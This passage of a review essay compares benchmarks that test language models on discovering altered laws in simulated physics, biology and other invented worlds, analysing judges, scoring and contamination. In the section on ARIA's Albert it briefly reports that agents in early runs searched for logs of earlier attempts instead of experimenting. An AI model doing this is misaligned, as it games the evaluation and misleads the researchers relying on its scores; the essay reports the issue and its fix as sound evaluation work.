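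Zhang (dongzhang84, 2026) put the cost of the first Aristotelian round at about $14 on the *PhysLit* GitHub page, so money was probably not the obstacle to a larger study. The page says that Zhang dropped an original plan for 15 worlds to work on the method first.

Among runs that had failed an earlier stage, the model reported no error when reviewing its own answers in 5 of 6 cases in the F = mv world, 7 of 9 in the Aristotelian world and 10 of 15 in Decay World. Zhang concludes that models are poor at spotting their own mistakes, but this evidence is limited because the model doesn't see the observations or the criteria again during the review. Zhang asks it, among other things, whether it used foreign concepts and whether its predictions follow from its rules. A model that overlooked an observation and then reasoned consistently could truthfully report no gap, and Zhang would count that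 as a missed error.

Zhang's measure also leaves out false alarms, so a model that always reported a mistake would score perfectly. In 15 of the 45 runs, the model passed all of the first three stages on content. How often it reported errors in those runs would show whether it can tell good work from bad.

### How far to trust the judges

dongzhang84 reports that the two judges disagreed on 36.67% of verdicts in the first Aristotelian round, which left 22 cases for a human to decide. Neither judge was consistently better. In the first audited round for each world, the human sided with the GPT judge in 14 of 17 disputes about content in the Aristotelian world, but with the Claude judge in 10 of 12 in the F = mv world and 12 of 18 in Decay World.

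Many of the Decay World disputes concerned the list of more than 20 banned words. In 16 of its 18 disputed verdicts, the GPT judge either reported words that were not in the answer or flagged words that were not on the list. At least four of the six verdicts that the human upheld were therefore right for the wrong reason. An ordinary word search would check for banned words more reliably than a language model.

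The human looked only at disputed cases, so any mistake both judges made went uncorrected. Huang and colleagues checked their judges more thoroughly. Five experts labelled a sample of 135 items for each judge. The judges' agreement with the majority of experts was between 0.77 and 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is about as high as the experts' agreement with one another. Zhang's 45 runs produced 135 answers in the first three stages, few enough for experts to grade them all.

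## DiscoverPhysics and other simulated worlds with altered laws

Zhang's models had to explain ten or twelve observations that someone else had picked. In DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark that researchers at Princeton, New York University and other institutions released in May 2026, the model runs its own experiments. It places particles in a simulated world, measures how they move and tries to work out the law behind the motion. The developers designed 22 such worlds by hand, most of which depart from textbook physics.

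### One force formula for every world

The worlds are flat and typically hold no more than about 35 particles. A simulator calculates the force that each particle exerts on each other particle, adds up the forces, moves everything forward by a small step in time and repeats. The size of the force on particle *i* from particle *j* has the general form

F(r, q_i, q_j, t)

where *r* is the distance between the particles, *t* is the time and *q* stands for a particle's charges. A charge here is any property that determines how a particle takes part in a force, as mass does in gravity.

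Each particle has a source charge *s*, which sets how strongly it produces the force, and a response charge *c*, which sets how strongly it responds to the force from others. Suppose the force on particle *i* from particle *j* is s_j × c_i / r, where r is the distance between them. Particle A has a source charge of 4 and a response charge of 0, particle B has 0 and 1, and they are 2 units apart. The force on B is 4 × 1 / 2 = 2, while the force on A is 0 × 0 / 2 = 0. A pulls B without being pulled back, which violates Newton's third law. The same formula covers fixed sources, probes that respond to forces without exerting any, and ordinary particles whose two charges are equal.

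Eleven of the worlds are public. In the simplest two, a source attracts a probe with a force that falls off as 1/r or as 1/r². In others, the force fades exponentially with distance, reverses direction at regular intervals, or switches between 1/r and 1/r² as if space had an extra dimension. One world adds a constant push to the north, and another adds an outward push that grows with distance. One of the hardest worlds has three kinds of particle that look alike to the model, and another has ten sources that the model can't see.

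### Two runs in the oscillator world

In the oscillator world, a source sits at the origin and the model releases a probe near it. The model sets the source's strength (p1), the probe's inertia (p2), its starting position and velocity, and the times of measurement. It has up to 16 rounds of experiments, and the prompt mentions only that the laws of physics may differ from our own. The hidden law is

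acceleration towards the source = 0.8 × (p1 / p2) × cos(πt/2) / r

The cosine is 1 at time 0, −1 at time 2 and 1 again at time 4, so the source alternately attracts and repels the probe. The table shows how far the probe moves towards the source if it starts at rest ten units away and both p1 and p2 are 1. For simplicity, the calculation treats the distance as ten throughout.

| Time | Movement under the hidden law | Movement under a constant pull |
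|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0095 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.065 | 0.160 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.640 |

At time 0.5, the two laws' predictions differ by only 0.0005, which is easy to miss in the random noise that the simulator adds to the measured positions. By time 4, the probe is back where it started, which a constant pull can't explain.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 first measured at a wide range of positions and times and noticed that the probes' velocities rose and fell. It then measured over much longer times, concluded in the third round that the force depended on time, and used a fitting tool to estimate the parameters in its formula. It submitted the correct law in the fourth round. In another run with the same settings, the same model guessed a steady 1/r force from its first results and then measured at ever shorter times, where a steady force fits the data. Its only request for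 a fit failed with an error. It submitted the wrong law in the fifth round, with eleven rounds unused.

A submission consists of a short written explanation and a Python function that predicts motion. The function may have up to five adjustable numbers, which the evaluators' program fits to the data the model has already collected. The program then tests the function on new particles. GPT-5.5's submission for this world included the strength of 0.8, the 1/r dependence and the four-unit cycle. Its error rounded to zero in all three test cases, and its explanation scored 10 out of 10.

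### What counts as a pass

A submission passes a world if its normalised error is below 0.1 and its explanation score is at least 0.9. The normalised error is the average squared distance between predicted and true positions, divided by the variance of the true positions. A function that always predicted the average position would have an error of about 1. Because the distances are squared, the limit of 0.1 allows a typical miss of up to √0.1, or about 32%, of the standard deviation of the true positions, though the developers describe it as 10% error.

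Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the explanation from 0 to 10 against a rubric that people wrote for each world, and the program divides the score by ten. In the world where the force fades exponentially, an explanation must describe the fading, put its range between 1 and 4 (the true value is 2) and give the correct roles of p1 and p2 to get full marks. An explanation that describes an ordinary attractive force with no fading gets 4 to 6.

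The developers ran eleven models five times in each world.

| Model | Mean explanation score | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.29 | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.24 | 1.0% | 4.5% |
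| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.23 | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.22 | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.14 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.10 | 0% | 0% |

*DiscoverPhysics* summarises this by saying that the two strongest models solved about half of the worlds. That is true of Opus, which passed 11 of the 22 at least once in five attempts, but GPT-5.5 passed only eight. Opus's single-attempt rate corresponds to 29 passes in 110 runs, all in those 11 worlds, so it succeeded in only about half of its attempts at the worlds it could solve.

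The developers also replaced the models' chosen starting positions with random ones. Opus and GPT-5.5 did worse with random positions, while the open models did about equally well, which suggests that the open models gained little from choosing their own. Opus kept improving as the number of rounds allowed rose from 2 to 16. GPT-5.5 did better than Opus when allowed few rounds, but its pass rate and explanations stopped improving significantly beyond four.

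### Why hidden structure defeats the models

One world has 30 fixed background particles of three kinds, with strengths of +1, +3 and −2, so one kind repels. All ten runs by Opus and GPT-5.5 submitted a law that gave every particle the same strength, and all ten failed the prediction test. Such a law works well at a distance. If there were ten particles of each kind, their strengths would add up to 10 + 30 − 20 = 20, and thirty identical particles of strength 2/3 would exert nearly the same pull from far away. Neither model released a probe close to a single particle, which would have revealed that particle's own strength.

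In the world with dark matter, 20 visible sources and 10 invisible ones attract the probes. No model proposed invisible sources in any run. Opus increased the strength of the visible sources until the distant pull was right, and GPT-5.5 invented a smooth force towards the centre. In one run, Opus measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible sources could explain and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion. The answer format makes this world harder still, because the ten invisible sources have twenty coordinates and a submission can have only five adjustable numbers. A model that suspected invisible sources would have to work out most of their positions beforehand and write them into its code.

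The developers analyzed 50 runs that failed the prediction test in the public worlds. The most common cause, in 15 runs, was that the model never considered the right kind of law. In ten runs, the submitted code mishandled particles that came very close to a source. In nine, the model failed to design an experiment that could separate rival explanations. This order differs from the developers' own explanation, which mainly blames too little experimentation. Opus 4.7 sorted the runs, including its own, so the counts are a rough guide.

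### When prediction and explanation come apart

GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction error of the eleven models, but its explanations scored slightly below Opus's. The benchmark's developers interpret this as a tendency to fit the data without revising its account of the underlying physics. The 0.02 gap in explanation scores is smaller than its margin of error, so it is weak evidence for that interpretation.

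The pass rates are better evidence. GPT-5.5 met the prediction threshold in 35 of its 55 runs in the public worlds, but only about 24 of its 110 runs across all worlds passed on both prediction and explanation. At least 11 runs therefore predicted the motion well enough but failed on the explanation.

The rubric may account for some of the lost marks. In the "fractional" world, the developers replaced the Laplacian, the operator behind ordinary gravity, with a fractional power of it. Qwen3.5 described the force as an inverse-square law. The model's function had an average error of only 0.0005, but its explanation scored 5 out of 10 because it didn't mention the fractional operator.

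The explanation may well have been correct. In two dimensions, the Laplacian raised to the power *a* produces a force proportional to 1/r^(3 − 2a), which is 1/r when *a* = 1 and exactly 1/r² when *a* = ½. In the second case, the force has a strength of 1/(2π), or about 0.16, which is the value Qwen3.5 reported. If the power is one half, as this match suggests, no experiment in that world could distinguish the "fractional" force from an inverse-square one. The judge also criticised the answer for missing a slower decay with distance, although an inverse-square force decays faster than a 1/r force.

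In the world with a plain 1/r² force, four of GPT-5.5's five runs found the right law but failed on prediction because of their numerical methods. One test particle heads straight through the source, where the formula gives an infinite force. The simulator avoids this with a small softening term, and the particle's path depends on the size of that term. One submission sent the particle to a position of −252.

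### The judge and the held-out worlds

Opus 4.6 was the only judge, and three of the eleven tested models are also Claude models. The developers note that Opus 4.6 scored GPT-5.5's explanations higher than Opus 4.7's when the models had 2, 4 or 8 rounds. This makes strong favouritism unlikely, but a slight bias could still account for Opus 4.7's narrow lead at 16 rounds. They also cite GPT-5.5's lower prediction error, which is irrelevant to the judge's bias because the simulator calculates it. A comparison with human markers, such as the one Huang and colleagues made with five experts, would be more convincing.

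The 11 held-out worlds protect the test if developers train models on the public ones, but they are not completely secret. Researchers can request access to them, and grading requires sending each world's rubric, which describes the hidden law, to the judge, a commercial model from a company whose other models are being tested.

Held-out worlds can also reveal contamination. If a new model does much better on public worlds than on held-out ones, it may have trained on the public ones. The two sets may not be equally hard, so the new model's gap should be compared with the gap for models finished before the benchmark came out, which the May 2026 results provide.

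Even the private worlds have limited novelty if they resemble the public ones. Exponentially fading forces, dark matter, the ether and extra dimensions all come from real physics or its history, and the developers acknowledge that their worlds are "deliberately curated rather than genuinely novel". A model therefore has to recognise which known idea applies, which is easier than inventing one.

### NewtonBench: altering known laws by fixed operations

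*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) systematically alters familiar laws from 12 areas of physics. The researchers represent each formula as a tree, with variables and constants at the ends of the branches and operations such as multiplication where the branches meet, and then change an operation or a constant. They also adjust the units of one of the law's physical constants so that the units on both sides of the equation still match.

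Huang and colleagues give an example in which gravity falls off with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. Doubling the distance then cuts the force to about 35% of what it was, compared with 25% under Newton's law. The unit of the gravitational constant must also contain metres to the power 1.5 instead of metres squared, so that the result is still a force.

Each area has three levels of difficulty with three altered laws at each level, 108 in total. According to *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), each law appears alone, in a simple system and in a complex system, where the model also knows the other equations, which makes 324 tasks. In a system, a model might measure only how long an object takes to fall and have to work out the force from that.

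Zheng and colleagues found that success fell steeply as the systems became more complex and that small amounts of noise hurt performance badly. Access to a code interpreter made some of the stronger models perform worse, because they began refining a formula before they had explored enough. Similarly, in DiscoverPhysics, more rounds lowered GPT-5.5's error without improving its explanations.

NewtonBench changes the operations in known laws as well as their parameters, although *DiscoverPhysics* argues that it only shifts the parameters. Several of the worlds in DiscoverPhysics themselves differ from textbook gravity only in the power of distance. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) identifies a clearer limitation of NewtonBench: the solver is given the relevant variables from the start. A model taking NewtonBench never has to infer that an invisible particle exists.

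Marking is simpler in NewtonBench. Both of these later studies have a language model check whether the submitted formula is mathematically equivalent to the true one, whatever the values of its constants. An answer of 1/r² therefore can't lose marks for leaving out an operator's name.

### SciLaws-Parallel: new terms in published formulas

SciLaws-Parallel, which Huang and colleagues published in September 2026, starts from 118 research problems in six disciplines, each with a published formula and real data. Language models propose changes to the formula, and a series of checks removes any that fail to run, fit the data badly or break known scientific constraints. A final judge picks one of the rest. For example, a formula for how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake can gain a new term for the energy that rock absorbs as the waves travel.

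A program then fits the new formula's constants to the real data and builds a simulator from the fitted formula. The simulator's noise comes from the differences between the formula and the data, with any local trend removed. If necessary, the program reduces the noise until the law accounts for at least 90% of the variation. The model being tested starts with no data and may run up to ten batches of experiments.

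To find out which published formulas the models already knew, Huang and colleagues gave them only the names, units and typical ranges of the variables and asked for the standard formula. A model counted as knowing a formula if at least three of its five answers matched the published formula. Eleven of the formulas were known to all 14 models, and 46 were known to none. Claude Opus 5.5 knew the most, 44.1%. Ten OpenAI models knew an average of 28.3% of these formulas and 58.8% of those in AI Feynman, an older collection of textbook equations.

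| | Formulas every model knew | Formulas no model knew |
|---|---|---|
| Models recovered at least the published form | 92% | 61% |
| Models recovered the full hidden law | 12–13% | 12–13% |

Knowing the published formula helped models find that part of the hidden law, but it made no visible difference to finding the rest. Many models averaged about half marks, partly because they usually found the published part and missed the new terms. GPT-6 was the exception, fully recovering the law in 42% of all problems and in 39% of those whose published formula no model knew. Its structure score was 14 points above GPT-5.5's, so the DiscoverPhysics results, which stop at GPT-5.5, probably understate what newer models can do.

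The audit has limits because a model that can't produce a formula from the variables' names may still recognise it when given data. The new terms are also meant to be plausible, so a model trained on seismology texts might propose energy absorption without inferring it from the experiments.

If the published formula already fits the real data well, calibrating the constants to those data may make the new term very small. The law as a whole then accounts for 90% of the variation, while the new term accounts for less than the noise. All 14 models recovered the published form of the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the absorption of light to the material it passes through, but none found the new term. Fitting the published formula to the simulator's output would show whether the permitted experiments can detect the difference.

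### LongChang: altered laws that nobody mentions

In DiscoverPhysics, NewtonBench and SciLaws-Parallel, the model's task is to find a law. In LongChang, which Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, the model is instead told to explore a simulated room with balls and boxes freely and report what it learns. It can push, throw and carry objects, and build devices such as a pendulum or a weighing platform. One scene follows ordinary physics, and 14 others each change one law. In one altered scene, downward acceleration is inversely proportional to the square root of mass, so a ball with four times the mass accelerates half as fast.

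In one scene, when a red ball and a blue ball collide, the red one turns blue and the blue one turns red. A second collision restores their original colours. The balls might be exchanging colours, or each might be flipping between red and blue. GPT-6 Astra ran a good experiment to distinguish these explanations. It made two red balls collide, which would leave both red if balls exchange colours but turn both blue if they flip. Both stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

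A run counts as a discovery only if its report states the complete law, including its conditions, and bases every claim on recorded experiments. GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs in altered scenes (7 of 42), and the other 11 models made none. Claude Opus 5 stated the correct law almost as often as Astra, in 16.7% of runs compared with 19.0%, a difference of one run, but the judge found adequate support in none of Opus 5's reports and in 97.6% of Astra's.

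Since one unsupported claim fails a report, a model that explores longer and claims more has more chances to fail. Opus 5 averaged 86 turns and Astra 39. The judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, from the same company as Astra, and Yang and colleagues did not have people check its marking. Opus 5's zero may therefore depend heavily on how strictly this judge treats an unsupported claim.

The instructions also do not match the marking criteria well. A model that correctly reports that two red balls attract each other has followed the instructions, but it fails unless it also works out how the attraction depends on distance and which other objects it affects. When Yang and colleagues told Astra to look for altered laws and gave it a clue for each scene, its discovery rate rose from 16.7% to 28.6%. Without the ability to build devices, the rate was 4.8%. Each condition had 42 runs, so chance could explain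 either difference. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 did not help, because Astra still stopped after about 40.

The scene with ordinary physics checks for false alarms, which Zhang's test of self-review did not do. The judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports on this scene because they claimed an altered law or gave an unsupported explanation. For example, DeepSeek's model inferred that a grey tile had less friction because its ball rolled further there, but the ball had already been moving before each push.

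### Few varied worlds or many similar ones

Each world in DiscoverPhysics can test a different idea, but a person has to design every new world and write its rubric. With 22 worlds, each one counts for about 4.5 percentage points. If we treat them as a sample of the worlds that could have been made, Opus's 50% is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 31% to 69%. DiscoverPhysics reports a margin of 0.3 points for Opus's single-attempt rate, but that margin covers only the random selection of attempts.

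NewtonBench's 324 tasks come from 12 areas, with 27 related tasks in each. A model that does well on one altered law of gravity will probably do well on the others, so the many tasks give a precise score for a narrow range of skills. As with CLadder, a developer could also train a model on the published alterations. SciLaws-Parallel has more variety, with 118 different starting formulas. However, each formula needs suitable papers and data, and every hidden law has to stay close to accepted science.

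In LongChang, language models can invent new scenes without human help. Yang and colleagues had Astra make three scenes from one of its own successful explorations, and found no complete discovery in any of Astra's reports on the new scenes. The three scenes are closely related, since all of them kept the original's ten-second pause in a force after any push.

A program could also combine features that people have designed, and the force formula in DiscoverPhysics would suit this. The program could vary the force's dependence on distance (four options), steady or oscillating strength, one to three kinds of particle, hidden sources or none, and a background push or none, giving 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 worlds. Because the program would choose each world's features, it could write the rubric as a checklist. But a model trained on some of these worlds could learn to check for the five features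 one by one, and would then do well on all 96. Held-out worlds would need at least one feature that no public world has, such as a force that depends on a particle's past positions.

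## Alien Biology and ARIA's five virtual laboratories

In most of the DiscoverPhysics worlds, a single force law explains everything the particles do, but biological systems have several layers of mechanism. Chemical reactions determine what a cell can build, which affects whether the organism survives, and that affects any species that feeds on it. *Alien Biology* (Oblinger, 2025) proposes testing AI agents (models that can take actions and see the results) on invented systems of this kind. Oblinger expects current systems to fail when they have to form a new concept, such as a pathway, during a task and then build a higher-level concept on it.

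### From molecules to species

A world in Alien Biology consists of parts inside other parts, with a count for each. In one of Oblinger's examples, a container holds 15,000 single-celled organisms and 300,000 particles of food, and each organism has 65 organelles that handle energy and 12 that form membranes. Processes turn some molecules into others, move them between parts, or add and remove parts. A simulator repeatedly applies every active process to the current state to get the next one.

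In the framework's software, called AlienBio or ABIO, molecules consist of atoms and have a "biosynthetic depth". On ABIO's *Molecule* page, this is zero for the counterparts of water and carbon dioxide and one to three for intermediate compounds. Each reaction has inputs, outputs and a rate. Under the simplest rate law, mass action, the rate is proportional to the concentration of each input. Another option is the Michaelis–Menten law, which describes many enzymes in real cells:

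rate = Vmax × S / (Km + S)

Here S is the concentration of the input, Vmax is the highest possible rate, and Km is the concentration at which the rate is half of Vmax. If Vmax is 1.2 and Km is 10, raising S from 10 to 90 raises the rate only from 0.6 to 1.08, whereas under mass action the rate would increase ninefold.

ABIO's *Generator Spec* describes hand-written templates for common structures, which a program fills in with random numbers. One template is an energy cycle modelled on ATP, the molecule that carries energy in real cells. Two molecules of ME1 combine into one charged ME2, which becomes ME3 when it releases its energy. Each ME3 then turns back into one ME1. Unlike the real cycle, this one halves the number of carriers with each turn, so eight ME1 become four. The cycle runs down unless ME1 enters from outside, so an agent that recognised ATP and expected the carriers to last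 would be wrong.

A species template connects an energy cycle to chains of reactions that build structural molecules, and other templates link species, for example by letting one feed on another's waste. The program can then add a background of random molecules and reactions. In one example it adds about five molecules and eight reactions. Checks called guards keep this background from interfering with the test. One guard rejects any random reaction that links two species, because an agent that correctly identified such a link might lose marks. When a check fails, the program tries again with a new random seed, removes the offending part or discards the world.

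Oblinger's white paper describes a more ambitious generator. It would learn general patterns from thousands of encoded processes in real biology, such as that metabolism often runs in cycles, without keeping the names of any molecules. When worlds are generated from templates, their variety depends on what people write into the templates.

### A disease in three molecules

A disease in AlienBio is a disturbance to a system that was in balance. According to the project's website (Oblinger, 2025), the software then compares the disturbed system with a healthy one, reports the differences as symptoms, and sets a diagnosis task with several candidate causes. In *Demo 04*, one disturbance produces two symptoms.

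The first system in AlienBio's *Demo Gallery* is small enough to follow by hand. Zynol turns into brevix and back, and brevix turns into corthan and back. Suppose, for illustration, that both forward reactions have a rate constant of 0.2 and both reverse reactions a rate constant of 0.1. The system is in balance when there is twice as much brevix as zynol and twice as much corthan as brevix. With 70 units in total, the balance is 10 of zynol, 20 of brevix and 40 of corthan.

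A disease halves the rate at which brevix becomes corthan, to 0.1. Brevix and corthan now turn into each other at the same rate, so the system settles at 14 units of zynol, 28 of brevix and 28 of corthan. The symptoms are a 40% rise in zynol and brevix and a 30% fall in corthan.

The effects continue in the higher layers. Organisms in ABIO can need a minimum amount of some molecule to reproduce. If this one needs 35 units of corthan, it stops reproducing and its population shrinks. Then a second species that lives on its waste starves. An agent that counted only populations might look for the fault in the second species, whose own chemistry is healthy.

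Measuring all three molecules does not settle the diagnosis either. If the disease had doubled the rate at which corthan turns back into brevix, the two rates would again be equal, and the system would settle at the same 14, 28 and 28. The agent can tell the diseases apart by injecting ten units of corthan, because the corthan level then initially falls by one unit per unit of time in the first disease and two in the second. A list of candidates that includes both diseases is fair only if the agent can run an experiment like this. ABIO's built-in guards do not check for diseases with identical symptoms, though authors can write their own guards.

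The task also matters. Oblinger lists five types: predicting an outcome, modelling a measurement, controlling it, curing a disease and creating something with specified functions. Suppose the agent treats the disease by adding 30 units of corthan. The system settles at 20, 40 and 40. Corthan is back to normal, which would complete a control task, but zynol and brevix are at twice their healthy levels, so the organism isn't cured.

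Halving the rate at which corthan breaks down would bring all three molecules back to normal, even if the fault lay in the reaction that makes corthan. An agent can therefore cure a disease it has misdiagnosed, so a test of understanding should also require the agent to identify the cause.

### Disclosure as a setting

Whoever designs a world sets how much the agent knows at the start, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example from the *Generator Spec*, the agent knows about 80% of the reactions. For each one, it knows the products and most of the reactants, but nothing about the rate. A separate setting covers dependencies between species, and at zero the agent starts out knowing none of them.

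The agent can pay to learn more. In the example, an investigation costs 2 and has an 80% chance of revealing a reaction's rate, while an experiment costs 3 and has a 50% chance of revealing a dependency. If the agent can repeat failed attempts with the same chance of success, finding a rate costs 2/0.8 = 2.5 on average, and finding a dependency costs 3/0.5 = 6 on average.

This setting lets an evaluator give one group of runs the full mechanism, as RELIC does, and make another group discover it, as Alchemy does. The gap between the two groups' scores measures how much of the difficulty lies in discovery. Most of the earlier tests don't allow this comparison. The visible fraction is a crude measure, though, because it matters which facts are missing. In the zynol system, hiding one of the four reactions leaves 75% visible whether or not the hidden reaction is the faulty one.

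*Experiments in AI Alignment*, a plan for using the framework, has a better scale for hidden dependencies, based on what the agent has to do to find them. Sampling alone reveals some links. Others require investigating one organism or tracing a chain of several steps, and some can be found only by forming a hypothesis and designing an experiment to test it. In one chain, species Alpha makes a molecule that Gamma needs, and Gamma makes one that Beta needs. The agent has to protect both Alpha and Beta, which seem to be in conflict, although harming Alpha would also harm Beta. The experiment would test whether the agent investigates first and tries its solution in a sealed-off region before using it everywhere.

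### Complexity, contamination and missing results

Oblinger proposes to set a world's complexity along four dimensions: the total number of parts and processes, the complexity of the functions behind them, the number of interacting parts in each subsystem, and the number of levels. He writes that evaluators can vary one of these and hold the others constant. In a regular hierarchy, however, the total number of parts, the number in each subsystem, and the number of levels can't be varied independently. For example, 64 parts at the lowest level can form two levels with eight parts in each subsystem, three levels with four, or six levels with two. Adding levels without adding parts shrinks the subsystems, so a change in scores could come from the extra levels or the smaller subsystems.

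Oblinger's guarantee against contamination is also too strong. He argues that the generator is too small to store the details of real biology, so its worlds can't contain them. But the code and templates are public, and a model could train on worlds made from them, as models may have done with CLadder's questions. Oblinger accepts that a model will already have general strategies, such as changing one variable at a time, and wants to measure how complex a problem it can solve with them. He compares this to multiplication, where someone who knows the method may manage two-digit numbers but not ten-digit ones. But a model trained on the public templates would also learn which structures to expect.

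The white paper, demos and experiment plan contain no scores for language models. The *Demo Gallery* compares only simple built-in agents called oracle, random and zero, although AlienBio also has an interface for language models. The design is therefore untested, as are Oblinger's prediction that current systems will fail at building concepts in layers and his assumption that results in alien biology would carry over to an alien chemistry or sociology.

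### Albert and its instruments

*An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) reports results from a simpler design. Rowstron and Chadha work at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK research funder, which published the benchmark in June 2026. Sceptics had told them that models can find only simple variations on rules they have already seen, however many instruments they are given. To test this, they built five virtual worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. Each world has about five rules that differ from Earth's, and several phenomena occur in it at once.

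The team has not published any of the hidden laws, to keep them out of the training data of future models. The instruments are also unnamed. Each world has three to six, and an instrument may change something in the world, measure something or do both.

The models work through Albert, a program that gives a language model five roles. The Explorer makes the first observations. The Theorist proposes several hypotheses, some riskier than others, and an experiment for each. The Director chooses which hypothesis to test, and the Technician carries out the experiment as planned. The Theorist, Director and Technician repeat these steps until the Director considers the theory complete. After 24 hours, it has to submit the best theory so far. When the record grows too long for the model to read, the Chronicler condenses the older part.

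Dividing the work this way helps the researchers see whether a failure came from poor hypotheses, poor choice of experiments, careless execution or lost information. They have not reported how often each happened.

In early runs, some agents looked for logs of previous attempts instead of running new experiments. This contamination comes from the test's own files, and it would occur even if the worlds were absent from the training data. Rowstron and Chadha now isolate each run.

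### Which rules the models found

A rule counts only if the submitted theory states it in full. Gemini and GPT models act as judges and have agreed on every run's score so far, and people have checked many of the results. Each model gets three runs in each world, and only the best counts. The model's score is its total across the five worlds, scaled to between 0 and 1.

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
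|---|---|---|
| Causal inference | all but one | all |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology | at most 3 of 5 | at most 3 of 5 |
| Genetics | at most 3 of 5 | at most 3 of 5 |
| Physics | at most 3 of 5 | at most 3 of 5 |

GPT-5.5's highest score was 0.72, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's was 0.64. If the causal world has five rules like the others, these scores correspond to finding 18 and 16 of the 25 rules. Rowstron and Chadha also tested older models, starting with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and saw a significant increase in capability over the six months before publication.

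Counting only the best run favours erratic models. Suppose one model finds three rules in every run, while another is equally likely to find two or four. Both average three, but over three runs the second model has a seven in eight chance of finding four at least once, so its expected best score is 3.75.

A model can also add guesses to its theory without risk, because the scoring doesn't penalise wrong rules. Rowstron and Chadha acknowledge this and hope to penalise false claims in future versions. LongChang's judge, by contrast, fails a whole report for one unsupported claim.

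No model found some of the rules in ecology, genetics and physics. These rules may be hard to discover, or they may be impossible to identify with the instruments provided. The second is possible even though the researchers describe the worlds as completely observable. Every molecule in the zynol system was observable, but two diseases still looked the same at rest. Outsiders can't check because the laws are secret. A program given a list of possible rules and only Albert's instruments could show whether experiments can distinguish those rules.

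Secrecy also makes it hard to answer the sceptics. GPT-5.5's full marks in chemistry show that it can find unfamiliar rules by experiment, but an outsider can't tell whether those rules are fundamentally new or small changes to known ones. Rowstron and Chadha ask whether using a model to help build such worlds might bias them in favour of models.

The researchers say that their worlds are not real laboratories and that they tested "scientific search behaviour", not "end-to-end real-world discovery". ARIA's announcement, *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), makes the stronger claim of observing such behaviour "in its purest form". The causal world includes random noise, but several of the others are largely deterministic, so a single experiment can often rule out a hypothesis, as real experiments seldom do.

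A second ARIA benchmark tested whether extra tools improve Albert. Albert had to mix 40 ingredients into the best possible material, with a penalty for each experiment after the first fifteen. In one version it could only use the instruments directly, and in the others it could also write code, keep notes on strategy between runs, or both. Across 50 runs of each version, the extra tools brought surprisingly little automatic benefit. With code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but ran about 159 experiments, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. Rowstron and Chadha report no such comparison for the five worlds, so it is unclear how much Albert's design affects the scores there.

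### Familiar words in an invented world

A layered world would need a very long description if the evaluator had to define every word. "Krel eats Kova, and Kova grows only on Krel's waste" is short because readers know what eating does to both species. But "eats" also suggests that Kova would flourish without Krel, when in this world it would starve. A model that predicted Kova would flourish might be applying ordinary ecology, as some models applied real physics in Zhang's Decay World, or it might have overlooked the second half of the sentence.

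Oblinger treats names as another part of disclosure. He uses the word "skin" for the names and descriptions that a world shows the agent, and the same rules can have several skins. In ABIO's *Alien Vocabulary*, the names of energy molecules start with ME and those of waste molecules start with MW. Reaction names keep the endings used in real biology, so "Strixolysis" breaks something down and "Strixogenesis" builds it up. Molecules whose function the agent has to discover get names such as MX1.

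Even the plainer skins can reveal a lot. In the *Generator Spec*'s worked example, the program replaces a name that includes the species and the pathway with "ME1", but the agent still sees the prefix and a label giving the molecule's role as energy. The built-in atoms on ABIO's *Atom* page are also real elements, such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen, although authors can define others.

The word lists are public too, and authors are supposed to take names from the top of each list, so Krel and Kova are likely to appear in many worlds. A model trained on the lists would have learned that MW means waste, which would make the same world easier for it than for an older model. Drawing new prefixes for each world would avoid this.

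Familiar words can also mislead the people who write the tests. One ABIO template, described as "mutualism", is supposed to make two species depend on each other. As printed, it lets Kova feed on Krel's waste, but nothing in it makes Krel need Kova. Unless another part of the software adds that need, an agent that correctly reported a one-way dependency could lose marks if the answer key is based on the label.

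Oblinger's design allows skins with names that fit the rules, meaningless names or misleading names, so an evaluator could present one world in all three versions to test directly how much words matter. The gap in performance between the first two versions would show how much familiar words help, and the gap between the last two would show how much false expectations hurt. CLadder's versions with nonsense words and false relations allow a similar comparison, but its questions include all the numbers needed, whereas an agent in Alien Biology would also use the names to decide which experiments to run.

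ARIA keeps the concepts of familiar sciences but changes the laws so that ordinary scientific intuition can mislead the models. The best results came from the causal world, perhaps because models had the fewest expectations to overcome there. GPT-5.5's success in chemistry counts against this explanation, and differences in the worlds' instruments and rules could also account for the results. Rerunning the same models with meaningless names for the instruments and quantities in the physics world could test the explanation without publishing any laws.

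## How difficulty is matched across invented worlds

Oblinger's plan to present the same rules under several sets of names has produced no results yet, but Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) did something similar with facts in *SynthWorlds*. They wrote thousands of encyclopedia-style pages twice, once with real names and once with invented ones. Apart from the names, the two sets have the same sentences, links and questions, so a difference in scores should come from what a model already knows about the real names.

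The program took a connected set of about 161,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts in the form "subject, relation, object". A language model then renamed the people, places and organisations. Each new name had to suit the type of thing it named and agree with related names, so when Vancouver became Metronis, George Vancouver became Altheon Metronis. The program also added 39 years to the dates.

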